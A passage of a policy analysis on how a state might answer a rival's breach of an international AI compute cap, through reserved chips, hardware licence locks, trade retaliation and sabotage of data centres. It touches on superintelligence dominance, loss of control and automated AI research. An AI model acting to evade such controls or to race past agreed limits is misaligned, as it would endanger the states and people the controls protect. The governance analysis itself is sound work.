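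The gap would also outlast the dispute. If A closed a site with 100,000 H100s to inspectors for sixty days, the chip accounts that Scher and Thiergart propose could leave up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations unexplained, raising the same doubt that started the dispute. A could keep full logs and let B check them later, but B would have to trust that the logs were complete. It seems better to withhold declarations first and let inspections continue for as long as possible.

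### Preparing a run without starting it

A can avoid some of these problems by preparing to train a larger model but holding off on the training run. It could prepare the site and the data, publish a schedule, and reserve 100,000 chips that keep serving users in the meantime. The run might begin on day 30, for example, unless B has admitted inspectors by then.

Gan does not propose reserving chips, but the model can be used to roughly estimate the value of readiness. In the main example, if a country can restart development as soon as it discovers cheating, the agreement remains worth its monitoring costs for 18.9 months. A one-month delay in restarting reduces that to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay reduces it to 10.9, because monitors have to catch the violation sooner, which costs more. Readiness matters even more between near equals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would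 catch up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 in the main example, so a two-month delay would use up almost half the time available.

A could return reserved chips to ordinary work the same day if B turned out to be innocent. But reserving chips would not offset a model that B already has. It also looks suspicious, since the dispute began when A saw chips arriving at a site in B. A should therefore declare the reserve and let B count the chips.

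B might object even to a declared reserve, because the chips that let A respond quickly would also let it cheat quickly. Scher and colleagues would allow the council that runs their proposed agreement to limit annual chip production, partly to prevent stockpiling that would shorten a state's breakout time. If A and B both kept large reserves, each would have less warning of the other's next run.

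A published date is also risky for A. If B ignores it, A must either start a run it may think dangerous or let the date pass and lose credibility. A milder version could use a restart date already agreed by both sides. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Gan summarises, has the United States and China pause development in 2035 and resume in 2040. Gan mentions an earlier scheduled restart as a remedy when a long pause becomes hard to police. A could also bring the date forward as a penalty, but both states would then return to the race sooner.

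A should say what would end each suspension. Weinberger wanted every American response in the 1980s to be reversible, and Scher and colleagues have a similar rule for the harshest measures in their draft, such as sabotage. A state taking such measures must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once those conditions are met. A could do the same for milder steps. It might resume declarations when B opens its logs, and release the reserved chips when inspectors have accounted for all sixty days. A return to the cap would be a poor condition, because B would meet it as soon as its run finished.

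### Making B's chips stand idle

A could instead demand that B give something up. If B used 100,000 chips for sixty days, it could switch off the same number for sixty days under inspection. Inspectors can check this fairly easily because it is much simpler to see that a chip is off than to find out what a running chip is doing. This penalizes B without anyone training another dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues propose something similar. Their draft requires chips to be switched off whenever inspectors can't be confident about their use, and it lets the council make a violator hand over hardware. The shutdown rule is a precaution, but it would become compensation if the chips had to stay off for as long as the forbidden run lasted.

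An idle period only as long as the breach would probably be too short. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle for sixty days wastes about $130 million of their value. A model good enough to justify breaking the agreement would surely be worth more than that to B, and A will not catch every violation, so the idle period would have to be several times longer. B would still have the model, although A would gain time to catch up within the cap. The main weakness is that B has to cooperate, and a state that refuses an inspection is unlikely to switch off a data centre because its rival asks.

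### Consequences agreed in advance

B might more readily accept a penalty it had agreed to before any dispute. Researchers have given such penalties less attention than detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, separates an agreement's rules, the institutions that punish violations and the technology that detects or prevents them, but examines only the technology.

Daley is one of the few to discuss consequences directly. His August 2026 article imagines an agreement weaker than A and B's, in which the United States and China could keep training large models as long as they declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. The two sides would decide beforehand what counted as a significant breach and what would follow. He suggests graduated consequences "such as enhanced inspection or suspension of reciprocal market access". He also wants monitoring during training and a quick way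 to challenge a suspicious run, because a system that discovers a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

Enhanced inspection fits that agreement well. If B fails to declare a run, extra inspections help A recover the information B withheld. They do less under a cap, since inspectors can't take away what B learned from the run. Daley also warns that closer monitoring can reveal commercial and military secrets, so extra inspections would be a real burden on B, which might resist them for that reason. He does not say how many extra inspections a given breach should bring, or for how long. A and B would have to settle this themselves, perhaps by doubling visits for six months after any run that B can't explain.

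The draft by Scher and colleagues also provides for extra monitoring, and its timetable is fast enough for a sixty-day run. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it, and must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. If either were the suspect, it could presumably block the inspection.

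### A four-month exit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how states should leave a compute cap. The proposed agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when states could safely relax the limit. Any member could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly someone could build a data centre. In Finke's example, a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind has bought enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a site for them. The fastest that anyone had completed a frontier data centre was about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it finished. The notice period is short compared with those in other treaties, as only about 28 per cent of the notice periods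 in a sample of 86 agreements were four months or shorter. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

This reasoning does not apply to a breach by a member, because B already has its data centre and could finish its run while A was still bound. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. That could discourage B from leaving in order to race, but A could not match B by withdrawing, because it would lose its own chips. Finke mostly leaves violations aside and expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

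### Keys to each other's chips

Finke mentions a stronger arrangement, in which each side holds keys to the other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them, but assumes it will not be available. The idea goes back at least to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which describes chips that would start a job only after several parties had approved it with a cryptographic signature. The paper compares this to the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

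Aarne and Petrie developed it into a mutual veto. Each chip would need a regularly renewed operating licence, and each bloc of states could refuse to renew the other's. They don't expect states to use the veto often. It is meant to give a state that is falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Scher and colleagues mention similar licences, along with switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave both out of their basic plan.

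For A, a licence would be a better tool than a matching run. Withholding licences doesn't create another dangerous model, and A can withhold them for as many chips as it thinks the breach deserves, then renew them if B is cleared. A could also respond to a small breach, such as B reporting that it has lost some chips, by refusing to license only those chips. A permanent shutdown switch lacks this flexibility.

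The timing would have to be right. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rules installed on a chip might expire after about three months, or one month at first. If licences also lasted three months, B could finish a sixty-day run before its licence ran out.

A false alarm could be very damaging, since B's hospitals and businesses may depend on the same chips. B could also respond by refusing A's licences. Either side might use the veto in an unrelated dispute. The locks would not restrict smuggled chips that never had them. If B secretly found a way around the locks, it could train freely while A's chips still needed B's approval, leaving A worse off than with no locks.

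The hardware isn't ready either. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure control processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A and B would also have to trust the locks, and Aarne and Petrie suggest the two states might design them together or each build overlapping parts. They would need to do all this before the first suspected breach, while they still trusted each other enough to hand over the keys.

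## Answering an AI breach with trade measures, export controls or sabotage

If State A cannot match B's training run, or thinks a second model above the cap would endanger its own people, it can retaliate by other means. It can put tariffs on B's exports, refuse to sell B chipmaking machines, or damage the data centre used for the run.

Such a response can hurt B without adding another dangerous model to the world. It also lets A use whatever strength it has. A country with half of B's chips can't quickly train a comparable model, but it may supply a mineral that B's factories need or buy a large share of B's cars.

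A and B have no common unit for comparing a training run with a tariff. If A refuses inspections because B refused them, both can see that the two acts are roughly alike. If A puts a 25 per cent tariff on B's cars because B used twice the permitted compute, B sees a new injury to people who had nothing to do with AI. B may respond with its own tariff, which A will count as a second offence, and the two states then have two disputes to settle. Even if B withdrew the model, A's carmakers could press to keep the tariff because they benefit from it.

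Export controls on AI chips come closest to an in-kind response, because they limit what B can train next. But they don't affect the 100,000 chips B already has. And if A already refuses to sell B its best chips for other reasons, A has little left to withhold.

### Ecuador's claim over bananas

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the most developed rules for retaliating in another field. A member that thinks another has broken the rules must first win a ruling. The loser then gets time to change its policy, which *Peculiarities of retaliation in WTO dispute settlement* (Anderson, 2002) puts at three to 15 months in practice. If it doesn't, and the two sides can't agree on compensation, the winner may ask permission to suspend some of its own trade commitments. Permission is almost automatic, since only a consensus of the members can refuse it. But *Dispute Settlement*, a training course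 from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, stresses that a member that retaliates without permission breaks the rules itself.

The retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm. If the accused member objects to the proposed amount, arbitrators set it, and neither side can appeal. The injured member should first retaliate in the sector where the violation occurred. If it considers that not to be "practicable or effective", it may turn to another sector under the same agreement. It may turn to a different agreement only if that would not work either and the circumstances are serious enough.

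Ecuador tested these rules after it won a case against the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, over their restrictions on banana imports. In November 1999 it asked to retaliate by $450 million a year, and it later put the damage to its whole economy at $1 billion. Ecuador bought too few European goods for tariffs to reach that sum, so it proposed instead to suspend commitments on wholesale services and intellectual property. The arbitrators' decision, in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002), lists the intellectual property rights Ecuador proposed to suspend, including the copyright of European performers and record producers, protected place names and industrial designs.

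The Europeans argued that Ecuador had to prove that retaliation in the same sectors would not work. The arbitrators put the burden of proof on the Europeans, but still checked whether Ecuador had looked at the facts objectively and reached a plausible conclusion. They took "effective" to mean strong enough to induce compliance, and wondered whether a small country could ever achieve that against a much larger one. They thought it was enough in such a case for Ecuador to look for the response that would do it the least harm.

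The European Commission records that Ecuador received permission in May 2000 for retaliation worth $201.6 million. Ecuador never retaliated, and it later gave up the right in a settlement under which, according to a WTO document, the Europeans adjusted their quotas and promised to rely on tariffs alone from 2006. This outcome is fairly typical, as Vidigal finds that governments seldom carry out WTO-authorised retaliation and mainly use the threat of it to get a settlement.

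The United States asked for $520 million in its own banana case and got $191.4 million. According to Third World Network, the European Union sought about $30 million from the United States in a recent dispute over Spanish olives and got $13.64 million. In both cases, as in Ecuador's, the arbitrators cut the claim by more than half. Claimants may ask for too much because they expect a cut, but A and B would have no arbitrator to make one. If each overstated its losses as much as Ecuador did and retaliated for the full amount, the responses would grow about elevenfold in three turns.

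### Equal trade and unequal harm

Kym Anderson, who served as one of the arbitrators, pointed out that even their figures measure trade rather than harm. Suppose B sells 100 machines abroad at $10 million each, and A bans the 30 that it usually buys. Measured by trade, the penalty is $300 million. But B finds other buyers for 15 of the 30 by cutting the price of all its machines to $9 million. It loses $1 million on each of the 85 machines it still sells, plus a total of about $7.5 million in profit on the 15 it no longer makes. Its loss is about $92.5 million, less than a third of the official figure. The ban also hurts A's own factories, which have to do without the machines or buy worse ones.

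Anderson also complained that retaliation does nothing for the exporters whom the violation hurt, and that it usually falls on industries that gained nothing from it. Anderson questioned the aim of equivalence too, since retaliation set at some multiple of the damage might get a violator to comply sooner. Downs and colleagues made a similar point about deterrence. In *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, Spamann questions whether any sensible standard exists for comparing the violation with the response.

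The damage from breaching a compute cap would be much harder to calculate than that from a trade violation. WTO arbitrators compare a country's actual exports with what it would have sold if the other side had obeyed the rules. They can start from customs records and the market prices of goods such as bananas. To value B's forbidden model, arbitrators would have to estimate what B will do with it and how much sooner A would otherwise have caught up.

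The WTO also allows retaliation only for violations that continue after the compliance deadline. Under such a rule, A could not retaliate if B trained one model in sixty days and then returned to the cap, unless the agreement explicitly treated keeping the model as a continuing violation.

Two features of the trade rules would still be useful. A could be required to explain its reasons before retaliating outside the field of AI, which would make B less likely to see a tariff as an unrelated attack. The two states could also agree in advance on a scale of penalties, such as a set number of billions of dollars in tariffs for each 10²⁵ operations above the cap. The scale would be arbitrary, but B would know what it was risking and A would find it harder to inflate its claim.

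### Tariffs, chips and rare earths in 2025

The United States and China retaliated against each other for most of 2025 without waiting for WTO rulings. The table lists the main steps. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply.

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | Put a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods | Put 10 to 15 per cent on selected American goods |
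| April | Added 34 per cent, raised this to 84 and then 125, and required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip | Matched the 34, 84 and 125 per cent, and required export licences for seven rare earths |
| 12 May | Cut the April tariff to 10 per cent for 90 days | Did the same |
| Late May | Restricted exports of chip-design software and accused China of breaking the truce | Accused the United States of breaking it |
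| June–August | Lifted the software restrictions, agreed to license the H20 and extended the truce | Eased the supply of rare earths and extended the truce |
| 29 September–10 October | Extended export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, then threatened another 100 per cent tariff | Widened its rare-earth controls, even to some foreign goods containing the metals |
| 30 October | Halved the first tariff and suspended the ownership rule for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans |

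The October deal, which Presidents Trump and Xi made in Busan, South Korea, was due to expire on 10 November 2026. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China confirmed its side of the extension on 9 November. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China will keep a 10 per cent tariff on American goods and leave another 24 per cent suspended. China also extended its waivers on mineral exports and the suspension of its special port fees. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that Washington extended its suspension of the ownership rule.

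The trade truce between the United States and China is shaky. The two governments have proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts but have not finished negotiating them. American courts have ruled against the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers. Washington plans to replace them under another law, and China has said it will adjust its own measures in response.

In the April exchange, the two sides retaliated tit-for-tat in tariff rates but not in the amount of trade affected. The United States was buying about three times as much from China as it sold there, so a US tariff covered about three times as much trade as a Chinese tariff at the same rate. When its tariff reached 125 per cent, China announced that it would ignore further US increases, since few American goods could still sell in China at that rate.

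China's most powerful response, its export controls on rare earths, did not mirror any US measure. The United States imports well under a billion dollars' worth of rare earths a year, so a WTO arbitrator counting the value of trade would have treated the controls as minor. Yet Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that their return could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. Each government could therefore judge the size of the response by whichever standard suited it, the value of the trade or the production at risk.

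This kind of leverage weakens with use. When Washington agreed to license the H20 again, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it and urged them to use domestic chips. China's rare-earth controls have given the United States a reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China. If a state cuts off a supply over a small breach, the same threat may not work against a large one later.

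The two governments recovered from the tariffs quickly, because a president can lower a tariff as fast as he raised it. They had more trouble agreeing on what the truce covered. Washington thought the September ownership rule closed a loophole in existing export controls, but Beijing saw it as a new restriction in the middle of a truce and widened its rare-earth controls ten days later. Washington treated that as the escalation. A and B could have the same quarrel if one of them tightened its chip export controls for ordinary security reasons while they were settling a dispute about the cap.

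Washington reacted more calmly to a partial breach in September 2026. Bessent complained that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm products, yet he extended the truce by two months. The short extension kept some pressure on China without punishing it.

None of these measures was a response to a breach of AI limits, because no such limits existed. The governments were responding to each other's announced policies, so they seldom had to establish whether the other side had done what they suspected. Their experience is useful for understanding how retaliation spreads across domains once it has begun, but it is a poor guide to how a government would act on sixty days of unexplained power use. These exchanges may also have made export controls less convincing as a penalty. If Washington has already relaxed a chip control as part of a deal over minerals,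 Beijing may expect to bargain its way out of the next one too.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Tariffs and export controls would probably be too slow to stop a sixty-day run. Sabotage might stop it before B had a model to copy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, perhaps even disarm their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, the others would be in danger too. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they think fear of sabotage should deter such bids. They think states are already in this situation, because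 AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

A rival would start with espionage, then escalate to covert operations that degrade a training run, more damaging cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain this escalation ladder to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside them.

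Unlike the other responses A might consider, MAIM is preventive. It does not depend on any agreement, and it targets a future danger rather than a past violation. But A could use the same methods to enforce the cap. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that wary states would be unlikely to accept a halt to development unless they could detect violations and stop them.

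The worst problem is that sabotage is most useful early in the run, when A knows least about it. After the run, B can store copies of the model in several places, so destroying the data centre would achieve much less.

Jason Ross Arnold develops this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An intelligence service that counts chips and data centres can miss progress from better algorithms, such as those behind DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The service might also miss a breakthrough that happens too quickly or in one of many scattered laboratories. And spying to monitor a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology.

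Arnold gives an example of a false alarm much like A's. One state sees another stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The first state sabotages the project and the second retaliates. If both states understand this danger, each may want to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their own proposals, which include inspections and other ways for states to check on each other. This is a fair answer if the alternative is a race without rules. It applies less well to A and B, which already have a cap and are choosing between sabotage and milder ways of enforcing it. Several of the milder options would also let A see more.

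### Where the line is and what crossing it costs

Other critics say that MAIM lacks clear red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human involvement. David Abecassis, a co-author of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, objected that this process might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. The reply is that the process would take months or years in most projections, and that an earlier red line could give rivals more time.

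They also defend some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. However, states have long experience of what counts as a devastating attack on a power grid, but no experience of fully automated AI research, which laboratories will probably approach gradually.

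A numerical compute cap, such as 10²⁶ operations per training run, would give A and B a much clearer line. But a hardware fault that took a run two per cent over the cap would not justify bombing a data centre. A would need a second, much higher threshold for sabotage, and B might treat any breach below it as fairly safe.

Researchers at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, raised a different doubt, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because it would lose its project whether it gave the project up or had it sabotaged. Iklé had made much the same objection to merely restorative measures.

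Sabotage wastes what B has spent on a forbidden model, but B may still expect to profit from trying to build one. Suppose the model would be worth 100 to B and the project costs 20. If A would stop 60 per cent of such projects, B's expected profit is 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20, so B should go ahead. A would have to stop more than 80 per cent of them to make the attempt unprofitable. That threshold would be higher if the attack spoiled only the run and B could reuse most of the chips.

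Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a state that races anyway. The state might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack, or spend research money on protecting its data centres. If it pressed on despite early, limited interference, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These are reasonable arguments that the threat could slow a race, but they give less reason to expect B to return to the cap.

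Sabotage can work as a graduated response only if B knows who is attacking it and why. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that a victim might not be able to identify the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless of who carries it out. But if A secretly spoils a training run, B may think its own equipment failed, repair it and start again. Even if B suspects an attack, it won't know what would end the attacks, and it might blame the wrong country.

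### A promise not to hit back

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement. It would let states take "protective actions", including cyber operations, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The draft justifies these actions as self-defence because international law doesn't allow force as a countermeasure.

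The draft sets more conditions than MAIM does. A state needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other means, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians and may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The agreement's council would review each case afterwards.

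Under the boldest clause, members would promise not to treat a measured protective action against them as a provocation and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If B kept this promise, A could destroy the data centre without retaliation.

The promise has some value because B would make it before knowing whether B would be the attacker or the target, and because a leader in B who wanted to avoid war could cite it. The targets and stopping conditions that A had to publish might also persuade B that the attack was not the start of something larger.

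But the clause protects only actions that meet the draft's conditions. Whether B was innocent or was guilty and denying the breach, it would say that the evidence was never credible, so the promise did not apply. The promise would therefore restrain B only if B admitted to building superintelligence in violation of the agreement and accepted an attack on its own soil as the proper consequence, and a state willing to do that would probably have shut the project down when A first asked.

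If B has nuclear weapons, A also has to consider how B's leaders would interpret its action. They would learn of explosions or failing computer systems before they had time to study A's public statement. They might fear for their military communications, especially if the data centre and the armed forces shared networks or power stations. Nuclear retaliation for a ruined data centre would be suicidal and is unlikely. B seems much more likely to respond with a conventional strike or a cyberattack on A's own data centres, and A would then have to decide whether to retaliate.

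The few precedents are discouraging. In May 2025 India attacked sites in Pakistan, also a nuclear power, and called the attack measured and non-escalatory. Pakistan struck back within days, and the two then agreed to a ceasefire. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day. Both exchanges stayed limited, but both targets retaliated. Hendrycks and colleagues also recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against it, although China did not yet have a bomb.

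This risk changes how much evidence A needs. The earlier threshold rule counted the harm from retaliation only when B was innocent, whereas a guilty B may fight back too. Let E be the expected cost of that fighting, which A risks in either case, and let C_f now cover only the other harm from attacking an innocent B. If the sabotage works, A should act only when

p > (C_f + E) / (C_f + C_m)

If C_f and C_m are both 100 and E is zero, A needs to be 50 per cent sure of a breach to justify the attack. If E is 60, A needs to be 80 per cent sure, so two independent alarms, which would make it 81 per cent sure, would barely be enough. Once E reaches 100, equal to the harm from the breach, even certainty would not justify the attack.

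## When an AI breach cannot be reversed

Sabotage might stop a forbidden training run before it finishes. But once B has the finished model, nothing A does can fully restore the earlier situation.

### What B would keep

When the Soviet Union demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar, anyone could see that it was gone, and building another would have taken years. Inspectors can also count warheads and watch technicians dismantle them. But Soviet engineers could not unlearn what they had learned from the SS-25's flight tests, which may be why Reagan's 1985 directive called that violation irreversible. Most of the gain from an AI model is also knowledge that would remain after the model was deleted.

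The model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Even if inspectors watched B delete ten copies, they couldn't show that there was no eleventh. B would still need chips to run a hidden copy, and inspectors can count chips. But if each weight were stored in one byte instead of two, the model would fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside an inspected facility under Scher and colleagues' draft. B couldn't serve millions of users with that many chips, but its researchers could keep using the model.

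B's researchers would also learn from the run which methods work at a scale A has never tried. Some methods may prove useful only in very large runs, and A could not discover those while it kept to the cap. B's engineers would learn how to keep 100,000 chips working on a single job.

B could also use the forbidden model to help build later ones, by having it write code, plan experiments and produce training data for smaller models. B could then return to the cap, pass every inspection, and still train better legal models than it otherwise would have.

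### Nine months of delay

Suppose A and B start level, and B's capability doubles every 3.6 months once it breaks the cap. A needs four months to detect the breach, two to decide on a response and three to restart its own large training runs. By then B has been growing for nine months, and its lead is

2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

If A then grows at the same rate as B, B stays 5.7 times ahead. To catch up, A would have to grow faster than B, and even if it doubled every three months, it would need another 45 months. Otherwise, B would have to stop growing for nine months.

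The 3.6 months is only an illustration. It comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The paper estimates how fast the length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling. Length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task, and the estimate uses the length at which models succeed half the time. A model that can handle tasks 5.7 times as long is not necessarily 5.7 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

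The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A change of up to 10 per cent in either direction would put B's lead after nine months between about 4.8 and 6.9.

The example also assumes that A makes no progress while it observes the cap but, as Finke notes, data and algorithms keep improving under a cap. If A's capability doubled every year under the cap, B would be about 3.4 times ahead when A restarted.

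### Three kinds of growth

A constant doubling time is only one possibility. Let A and B now stand for the two states' capabilities, and suppose that State A's grows according to

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

Here k sets the basic pace of growth, and ε (epsilon) describes whether greater capability makes the next percentage gain easier or harder. State B's capability follows the same equation, so the ratio B/A changes at a proportional rate of k(B^ε − A^ε).

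If ε is negative, the leading state grows by a smaller percentage than the other, and the ratio shrinks towards one. If ε is zero, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays constant. If ε is positive, the leader grows by a larger percentage, the ratio keeps rising, and growth speeds up so much that capability in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. In reality, limits on chips, electricity or ideas would stop this acceleration before then.

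The table gives B's lead in each case. Both states start at a capability of 1, growth begins at a rate that would double capability every 3.6 months, and A makes no progress for nine months.

| Value of ε | When A restarts | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 13 | 49 |

In all three cases A stays exactly nine months behind B, because it follows the same path nine months later. The cases differ in how large a capability lead those nine months give B. With ε at 0.1, B's capability would become infinite about 43 months after A restarted.

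The proportional response therefore depends on ε. If ε is negative, a matching run makes sense because the lead that remains afterward will fade. In that case, A can also take time to investigate, and a penalty based on B's early lead of 3.5 would look excessive two years later.

If ε is zero, a matching run keeps A from falling further behind but never removes B's lead. A would do better to measure its response in units of time. B could cancel its advantage only by stopping for as long as A was delayed, or by giving A its model.

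If ε is positive, the size of B's first run is a poor guide to the advantage the run will eventually bring. A response that matches the harm so far will soon be too small, but one that matches the harm A expects could be almost anything, including sabotage. The legal test also fits badly, because it starts from the injury A has already suffered, and most of the injury would still be to come.

A government that wrongly believes ε is positive has the same reason to strike early. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union because he feared its rise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the dangers of a race. They also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, so even a rapidly growing lead in AI might not bring a matching lead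 in power.

### Whether AI progress compounds

AI already does a large share of AI research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that AI agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day that a human researcher does. But overall progress will probably lag behind such measures, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), because research has many bottlenecks and people still choose what to pursue. The agents' performance is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November 2026 they completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference.

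The most direct evidence on compounding comes from the AI company Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

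In the equation, the percentage growth rate is kA^ε. Capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If that tenfold rise caused the growth rate to double, ε would be about 0.3. If it multiplied the growth rate by 1.1, ε would be 0.04, and if it multiplied it by 2.9, ε would be 0.46. These rough figures mix two different measures of capability and assume that the models' own improvement caused the whole acceleration. Researchers may instead have had a large one-time gain from adopting good AI tools, which would raise k and leave ε at zero.

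Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI may have to multiply researchers' labour about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and they use up the easy ideas first. Diminishing returns like these lower ε. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound extremely quickly, because each better model would multiply the labour again. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns so far, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

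Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI progress would accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute. For that to happen, better AI must add enough research labour, that labour must add enough to total research effort, and that effort must produce enough further improvement. Davidson finds the first of these effects much stronger than expected. The doubled pace also counts against the view that a shortage of compute would cancel the benefit of extra labour from the start, but such a shortage could still appear later. Davidson concludes that the question of acceleration "could go either way".

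Davidson adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration. If this halved B's doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, B's lead over A after nine months would be 32 instead of 5.7, with ε still at zero.

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance. In a November 2026 debate, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had recently moved towards the faster view, predicting in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

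*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes a sceptical view of the same period. It compares extrapolations of METR's trend with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Messy work inside a company is probably a better guide to research than tests with clear answers. But a model can speed up research a good deal by doing many short tasks, as the estimate for Anthropic suggests.

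The evidence for a fast pace is clearer than the evidence for a positive ε. A cannot rule out a positive ε, but it would be unwise to attack on the assumption that ε is positive.

### Whether a lead lasts

AI developers have so far found it hard to build a long lead over their rivals. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only months. These short gaps suggest that advantages erode quickly, because followers read published research, hire experienced staff and learn from the leader's products.

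A would have fewer of these opportunities, since B would keep a forbidden model secret. A steady gap in months is also weak evidence about ε, because two developers on the same growth path stay the same number of months apart whatever the value of ε. Only a shrinking gap would show that the follower was catching up. Even a few months can matter when progress is fast. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a seven-month lead is a factor of about 3.8.

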